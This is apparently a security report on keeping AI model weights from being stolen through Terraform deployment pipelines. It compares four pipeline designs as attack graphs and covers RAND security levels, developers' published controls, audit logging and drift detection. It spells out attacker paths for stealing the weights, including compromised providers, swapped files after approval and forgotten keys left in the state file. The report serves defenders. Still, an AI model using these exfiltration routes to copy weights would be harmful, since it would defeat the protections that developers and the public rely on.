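A few people hold the credentials for the management account, and no AWS policy inside the organization restricts them. AWS also lets that account delegate policy management to a member account, so an assessor should check who can sign in there. An attacker who compromises these people gets past every organization-level deny. That is much harder than getting one bad change into a busy repository, and it leaves a record in an account with almost no other activity.

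### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, describes five security levels. Each level adds measures to the one below it and is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks for calibration, not as a compliance standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks on access to weights |
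|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant groups only; a log of which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; keys in a key management system; hardware security keys for sensitive actions; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two approvers for changes to sensitive code; no permanent access; caps on the number of people; no access for third-party services |
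| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles weights; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage or special hardware; no one works on the system alone; keys that nobody can recover |

SL3 caps how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

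RAND's definition of a sensitive interaction at SL2 includes "any code or configuration files that affect the security of the system". This clearly covers a Terraform file that sets a bucket policy, although RAND's measures on weight access don't name Terraform or deployment pipelines. Under SL3, two people must therefore approve every change to that file, and nobody may be able to bypass the rule.

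Several of the measures are stricter for a pipeline than they appear. If an apply role can rewrite the checkpoint bucket's policy, anyone who can get a change applied on their own can copy the weights and should count toward the cap of 20. Read strictly, the SL3 ban on third-party access would also rule out a hosted Terraform service whose runners hold that role.

An attacker who controls two employees' computers can get around two-person approval by proposing and approving a change overnight. RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 is meant to give other people time to see the change. GitHub's protected environments can delay a job for a set time, so the weight store's pipeline can easily adopt this measure.

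The limits on outgoing data are harder to apply to cloud storage. One SL3 option caps total output at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, copying the full weights would take at least a century. RAND suggests assuming that a copy a tenth of the size would be enough for a thief, and that would take at least ten years. S3 doesn't offer customers such a cap. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services can't meet SL4's requirements for isolated storage, and says nobody can currently achieve SL5.

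An ordinary KMS key also seems to fall short of SL5, because a customer who is locked out of a key can ask AWS Support to restore control, while RAND asks that losing the key mean losing the data. Few companies would accept that risk for their only copy of a model.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives the fullest account of a deployment pipeline. OpenAI uses infrastructure as code on Azure and restricts who can create, access or trigger the pipelines. Several people must approve a merge to the deployment branch. The pipeline enforces the expected configuration on every change, usually several times a day, so it should reverse most unauthorized edits within hours.

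OpenAI also requires several people to approve access to storage that holds weights. Access grants expire, the storage uses a private network connection, and the research environment can send data only to approved destinations. OpenAI doesn't say whether the approval rule applies to the pipeline's identity, or whether plans and applies use separate identities. An identity that could list the storage accounts' keys might not need a grant.

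Anthropic described its controls in May 2025, when it adopted AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it applies to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. To access weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. Repositories for security infrastructure require signed commits, and some changes need additional reviews. Anthropic also reviews the security of infrastructure changes and limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, though it called these limits preliminary.

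That report covers build pipelines, which turn source code into software, but doesn't discuss pipelines that change cloud permissions. The two-person rule as written applies to employees, and a deployment role isn't one. ASL-3 also excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. An engineer who can change the weight store's Terraform files may have no formal access to those systems but be able to obtain it, so a company has to decide whether that engineer is one of the excluded insiders.

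Later documents come closer to describing this problem but don't mention it explicitly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. A pipeline's role is an automated account, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted roles that could grant themselves access. The company also blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and runs an automated review of infrastructure code before it merges. That review can catch a bad policy, but it protects the plan job only if it finishes before the plan starts.

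As of October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to substantially harden internal systems by July 2027. The company has also prototyped its main workflows under extreme security practices to learn the drawbacks of working on isolated networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports fewer standing privileges and better security logs in the company's research environments. Neither document mentions deployment pipelines.

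The lack of published information is weak evidence about the companies' actual controls, because OpenAI deliberately withholds details of how it detects intruders and Anthropic removes sensitive parts from its public roadmap. An assessor should ask a developer directly which automated identities can change the access policy on a weight store, since no published answer exists.

### Reads that should never happen

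The evaluation role reads weights all day, so an intruder using it can hide among ordinary downloads. A deployment role has no reason to read a weight file, so a single read by that role, or even an attempt that AWS denies, justifies waking someone up. False alarms should be very rare, so the company can also automate a response, such as blocking the role's sessions.

This alarm works only if the company has turned on the right logs. On AWS, CloudTrail records reads of S3 files only when data events are enabled. It also records KMS decrypt requests unless someone excludes them, which gives a second trace of the same download. On Google Cloud, administrators must enable Data Access audit logs for Cloud Storage. On Azure, they must turn on resource logs for the storage account, though the activity log records requests to list account keys by default.

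The logs should go to an account that the deployment role can't access. A member account can't change an organization-wide trail that the management account set up. To test the arrangement, someone can put a small decoy file in the checkpoint bucket and try to read it with the deployment role once a quarter, checking that AWS denies the request and that the alarm goes off.

An alarm can come too late to prevent a theft, because CloudTrail usually takes several minutes to deliver an event and a thief with many machines could copy a large model in about that time. The company therefore has to rely on deny rules to stop the copying and on the alarm to learn of the attempt.

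The logs can also be used to detect a malicious provider that adds a reader during an approved apply. The saved plan lists the approved changes, and CloudTrail records the requests that the apply role sent. A program outside the pipeline can compare the two and raise an alarm if a policy edit appears only in CloudTrail. It should also compare the policy text, because a provider could hide an extra reader in an approved edit.

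### Drift detection

Drift is a difference between the configuration and the real cloud settings. Teams look for it by running a plan on a schedule with no changes to apply. If an intruder edits the checkpoint bucket's policy outside Terraform, the next scheduled plan shows the difference.

In a large company most drift is harmless, and engineers learn to ignore the alerts. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents tfdrift, an open-source tool that sorts drift into four levels of severity. Changes to access policies, key policies and public access settings count as critical, and changes to tags count as low.

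Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes into an AWS sandbox with more than 150 workspaces and 847 resources. Only eight affected security, and 34 came from automatic scaling. An ordinary plan reported all 62. Showing only the two highest levels cut the alerts by 73%, to 17, and ignoring expected changes cut them to 12. Both settings kept seven of the eight security changes. The paper reports this as 94%, but seven of eight is 87.5%, and Bhagvanthakur cautions that the sample is too small for a precise rate. The tool had rated the missed change, to a Lambda function's language version, as medium.

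In the same test, 80% of the workspaces couldn't be scanned at first because files with their input values were missing. After Bhagvanthakur made the tool find those files automatically, 85% of scans succeeded. A workspace that fails to scan produces no drift alerts, so a lack of alerts can mean that scans are failing.

A weight store doesn't need this filtering. It has few resources and no automatic scaling, so the team can investigate every difference. The tool also rates a change by the setting it affects and ignores the new value, so adding a reader to a bucket policy gets the same rating as removing one.

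Scheduled plans cover only resources in the state file, so they miss a new role or KMS grant that Terraform doesn't manage. They also miss any edit that a malicious provider hides. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer doesn't use Terraform and can report buckets and keys that outside accounts can reach, including through grants. Its findings should go to the security team's account, which the weight store's pipeline can't change.

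## Four pipeline designs compared as attack graphs

Separate roles, deny rules and extra approvers each block some routes to the weights and leave others open. Counting the open routes makes the designs easier to compare. The model below is this report's own illustration. Its numbers come from counting steps in a simplified pipeline and have not been tested against a real one.

### What the graph counts

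An attack graph maps the ways an attacker can reach a goal. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) defines it as G = (S, →, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, → is the set of possible moves between them, S₀ is the set of possible start states, and Sₛ is the set of success states. An attack is a sequence of moves from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ. Here, a state is whatever the attacker controls, such as an account or a program in the plan job, and success means having a copy of the weights.

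Some steps have several preconditions. If a merge requires two approvals, compromising one approver's account is not enough. *Safety Graph* (2026), which models attacks on industrial equipment, represents such steps in an AND-OR graph, where a step becomes possible only when the attacker meets all its preconditions. A path here is therefore a set of steps that together reach the weights and that fails if any step is left out.

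The model uses three measures:

- the number of paths to the weights
- the number of steps in the shortest path
- the fewest people whose accounts the attacker must control, including the account they start with

Idika and Bhargava's *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application* shows why a single measure can mislead. It compares a network that has seven one-step attack paths with a network that has a single one-step path and several longer ones. The shortest path is one step in both, although the second network is clearly safer. Counting the paths instead would ignore their length, so a one-step path would count the same as a ten-step path.

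### The designs and the starting points

| Design | Plan role | Apply role | Approvals to merge | Organization-level denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Administrator | The same role | One | None |
| B | Broad read-only | Administrator | One | None |
| C | Metadata and the state file | Administrator | One | None |
| D | Metadata and the state file | Administrator of a separate weight account | Two people other than the author | Only the evaluation role can read checkpoints, and the apply role can't change access to them |

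The attacker starts from one of three positions. One is an engineer's stolen account that can open a pull request but not approve it. Stolen accounts often reach beyond their owners' projects. Zorz reports that in the November 2026 campaign, 10,431 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the account didn't own.

Another is a compromised Terraform provider that the company's pipelines already install. The December 2026 theft from HashiCorp's build systems makes this plausible.

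The remaining position is an insider who can approve and merge changes.

### Assumptions

- The weight store is on AWS and has a customer managed key with the default key policy.
- In A, B and C, the same key encrypts the state file, so the team lets the plan role decrypt with it. In D, the state file has its own key.
- A plan starts automatically on every pull request, and hostile code in a plan or apply job can use that job's role and read the state file.
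- The state file holds no working credentials.
- In A, B and C, one approver can get a change merged alone, for example by approving a pull request that their own coding agent opened. In D, nobody can bypass the two approvals.
- In D, the organization's rules are in their own repository, with the same approvers and the same approval rule. One change there can remove all the denies.
- In D, the pipelines for the weight account and for the organization's rules both use an older provider version that the attacker doesn't control.
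- Plan and apply run on separate, clean machines, and each apply runs exactly the commit that the approvers saw.
- The attacker at a user account writes the hostile change from that account. The attacker behind the provider has no accounts.

The assumption about reading state is cautious. HashiCorp's *Security model* for HCP Terraform says that anyone who can upload configuration and start a run has indirect access to the workspace's state. But trackr.live's *Plan Before Review* (2026) notes that Terraform may use separate identities for the state storage and the cloud, so a program in the plan job doesn't always get the whole state file.

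Design D is simpler here than a full deployment would be. The key stays in the weight account, and there is no separate role for setting access policies, so any change to access starts with a change to the organization's rules.

### The steps

| Step | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | An account that can open a pull request | Code in the plan job | A, B, C, D |
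| Load in plan | The compromised provider | Code in the plan job | A, B, C |
| Load in apply | The compromised provider | Code in the apply job | A, B, C |
| Enlist | An account in the repository | One more approver, by theft or persuasion | A, B, C, D |
| Merge | Enough approvals for a change to the weight store | Code in the apply job | A, B, C, D |
| Lift | Enough approvals for a change to the organization's rules | Removal of the denies | D |
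| Read in plan | Code in the plan job | The weights | A, B |
| Share in plan | Code in the plan job | Access for an outside account | A |
| Read in apply | Code in the apply job and, in D, Lift | The weights | A, B, C, D |
| Share in apply | Code in the apply job and, in D, Lift | Access for an outside account | A, B, C, D |
| Copy | Access for an outside account | The weights | A, B, C, D |

"Share" stands for every permission change that lets somebody else read the files, including policy edits, KMS grants and replication. Listing them separately would raise the path counts without changing the other two measures. The approvers are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker enlists.

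With the stolen engineer's account in design A, the paths are:

1. Propose, Read in plan
2. Propose, Share in plan, Copy
3. Enlist, Merge, Read in apply
4. Enlist, Merge, Share in apply, Copy

This makes four paths, the shortest of which has two steps and needs only the stolen account. For the provider, Load in plan replaces Propose, and Load in apply replaces Enlist and Merge. The insider doesn't need Enlist in designs A, B or C. In design D, both account holders need Enlist twice, then Lift and Merge.

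### The results

| Design | Engineer's stolen account | Compromised provider | Insider who can approve and merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 paths, 2 steps, 1 person | 4 paths, 2 steps, 0 people | 4 paths, 2 steps, 1 person |
| B | 3 paths, 2 steps, 1 person | 3 paths, 2 steps, 0 people | 3 paths, 2 steps, 1 person |
| C | 2 paths, 3 steps, 2 people | 2 paths, 2 steps, 0 people | 2 paths, 2 steps, 1 person |
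| D | 2 paths, 5 steps, 3 people | No path | 2 paths, 5 steps, 3 people |

Moving from design A to design B takes write access away from the plan role, which removes Share in plan. Every cell loses one path, but the shortest path and the number of people stay the same because Read in plan remains and was already the shorter path. The removed path is the one that leaves a record by default.

B's result depends on the shared key. If the state file had its own key and the plan role couldn't decrypt checkpoints, Read in plan would disappear and B would have the same numbers as C. In this model, giving the state file a separate key protects against weight theft as much as narrowing the whole plan role does. A broad read-only role still exposes other things the graph doesn't include, such as stored passwords.

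**From B to C.** The plan role loses access to the checkpoint files, which removes Read in plan. This is the largest gain against an engineer's stolen account. In design B, an attacker with that account could read the weights after opening one pull request. In design C, the attacker must also control an approver. An approver can merge alone in this design, so an attacker who controls one doesn't need the engineer's account.

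The shortest paths for the provider and the insider don't change, because both already have a way into the apply job, where the administrator role is as powerful as before. Taking read rights away from that role would remove one path and lengthen the shortest path by one step, but Share in apply would remain.

**From C to D.** The denies leave the account holders' last two paths in place but add a precondition to Read in apply and Share in apply. The path count stays at two, while the shortest path grows to five steps and the number of people rises to three. A team that looked only at the number of paths would conclude that D was no better than C against a stolen account or an insider.

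The insider and the stolen engineer's account have the same numbers in D because neither can approve its own change. An insider could also approve a change submitted from a stolen ordinary account and recruit one more approver. That still takes three people, although an ordinary account is probably easier to steal than an approver's.

Only design D closes the attack paths through the provider. Separating the plan and apply roles barely limits the provider, because it runs in both jobs. D has two independent defenses, the older provider version and the deny rules.

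### A storage key left in state

Suppose the state file contains a permanent access key that grants permission to read and decrypt the checkpoints. Somebody may have created it for an evaluation machine outside AWS and forgotten it. The key adds two steps to the graph. Hostile code in either job can take the key, and the attacker can then use it to download the weights from anywhere.

| Design | Engineer's stolen account | Compromised provider | Insider who can approve and merge |
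|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 paths, 2 steps, 1 person | 6 paths, 2 steps, 0 people | 6 paths, 2 steps, 1 person |
| B | 5 paths, 2 steps, 1 person | 5 paths, 2 steps, 0 people | 5 paths, 2 steps, 1 person |
| C | 4 paths, 3 steps, 1 person | 4 paths, 2 steps, 0 people | 4 paths, 2 steps, 1 person |
| D | 4 paths, 5 steps, 3 people | No path | 4 paths, 5 steps, 3 people |

The important change is in design C, where an engineer's stolen account is enough again because the attacker can open a pull request, take the key and use it. That path has three steps, the same as the old shortest path through an approver, so the step count doesn't change. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) describes this limitation from the defender's side, where countermeasures can make a network safer without changing its shortest path.

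In D, the key is useless until somebody lifts the denies, because its owner is not the evaluation role, so both new paths include Lift. If the team had exempted the key's owner to keep an old evaluation script working, the attacker would need only the stolen account and three steps, as in C. On Azure, a rule that keeps storage account keys disabled has the same effect as the deny.

The same problem can arise without a secret in state. HashiCorp states that plan and apply on HCP Terraform can access all of a workspace's variables, so a permanent key stored as a variable is just as exposed. For this reason, HashiCorp treats the "plan" permission as equivalent to "write" in security terms.

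### The same provider version in the weight account

If the weight account's pipeline upgrades its provider along with the rest of the company, the compromised provider runs in both of that account's jobs. In the plan job it can read only metadata and the state file. In the apply job it has an administrator role, but the deny rules stop that role from reading checkpoints or changing who can read them.

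Design D's provider cell therefore stays at "no path". This holds even if the state file also contains the forgotten key, because the denies cover that key too, but the denies are then the only thing blocking a path.

If the pipeline that deploys the organization's rules also uses the same provider version, the provider can remove the deny rules without any approvals. It does this in that pipeline's apply job, then reads the weights in the weight account's apply job.

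| Where the compromised version runs in D | Result for the provider |
|---|---|
| In neither pipeline | No path |
| In the weight account's pipeline only | No path |
| In both pipelines | 2 paths, 4 steps, 0 people |

That is only two steps longer than in C. Two approvers don't help, because the provider makes its changes during applies that they approved for other reasons. An assessor with time to check only one provider version should check the one that deploys the organization's rules.

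### When the approved commit isn't what runs

Some real pipelines violate the assumption that each apply runs exactly what the approvers saw. A job may fetch a branch by name after the approval, and somebody may have changed a file on that branch by then.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies approvals that cover a single file, such as a workflow, when the run also reads other files. In the history of 20 public repositories, 542 ordinary, non-malicious commits changed a file that the run reads, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. Hossen chose repositories whose deployments depend on several files, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

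In one demonstration, Hossen edited a Terraform file after approval so that a deployed role could write to a storage bucket, and a check on the approved workflow file still passed. In another, a one-line edit reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

In design C, this adds a step in which the stolen engineer's account swaps a file after someone else's change has been approved. The attacker can then read the weights in two steps with one account, so the cell becomes 4 paths, 2 steps, 1 person, the same as design A. Running the exact approved commit prevents this, and should rarely make a fresh approval necessary because a weight store's repository changes so seldom.

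### What the counts leave out

The graph covers only the pipelines for the weight store and the organization's rules. The evaluation role can read the weights in all four designs, and another pipeline usually manages the machines that use that role. If that pipeline installs the compromised provider, the provider could start a program on an evaluation machine and read a checkpoint there. The provider cell for design D would then have at least one path, and no deny rule on the weight account would remove that path.

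Counting steps also ignores difficulty, since opening a pull request and winning over a second member of the security team each count as one step. *Compromise graphs*, described in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), label each step with the time an attacker would probably need and compare defenses by the total. Other measures, which *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) reviews, give each step a probability and may update it as new evidence arrives.

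Idika and Bhargava avoid probabilities because they consider them impractical to obtain. They note that difficulty scores only rank the steps, so adding them isn't mathematically sound. They treat the number of steps as a lower bound on the real difficulty, and the step counts in the tables above are also only lower bounds. Attackers don't always take the shortest path, since they may have better tools for a longer one.

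Counting people overstates the attacker's difficulty when the accounts aren't separate problems, for example when one phishing campaign catches all three employees or the same administrator manages all their laptops. D's advantage over C would then shrink a lot.

The graph also leaves out the chance of getting caught, which differs between steps that look identical in the table. trackr.live recommends watching the runner for unexpected programs that Terraform has started, directly or through a provider. That could catch a script from a hostile pull request, but it would miss a malicious provider that does everything inside its own process, because no new program appears. Lift, by contrast, changes an account where almost nothing else happens, and it needs two approvers.

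Real thefts could show which steps deserve more weight, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025.
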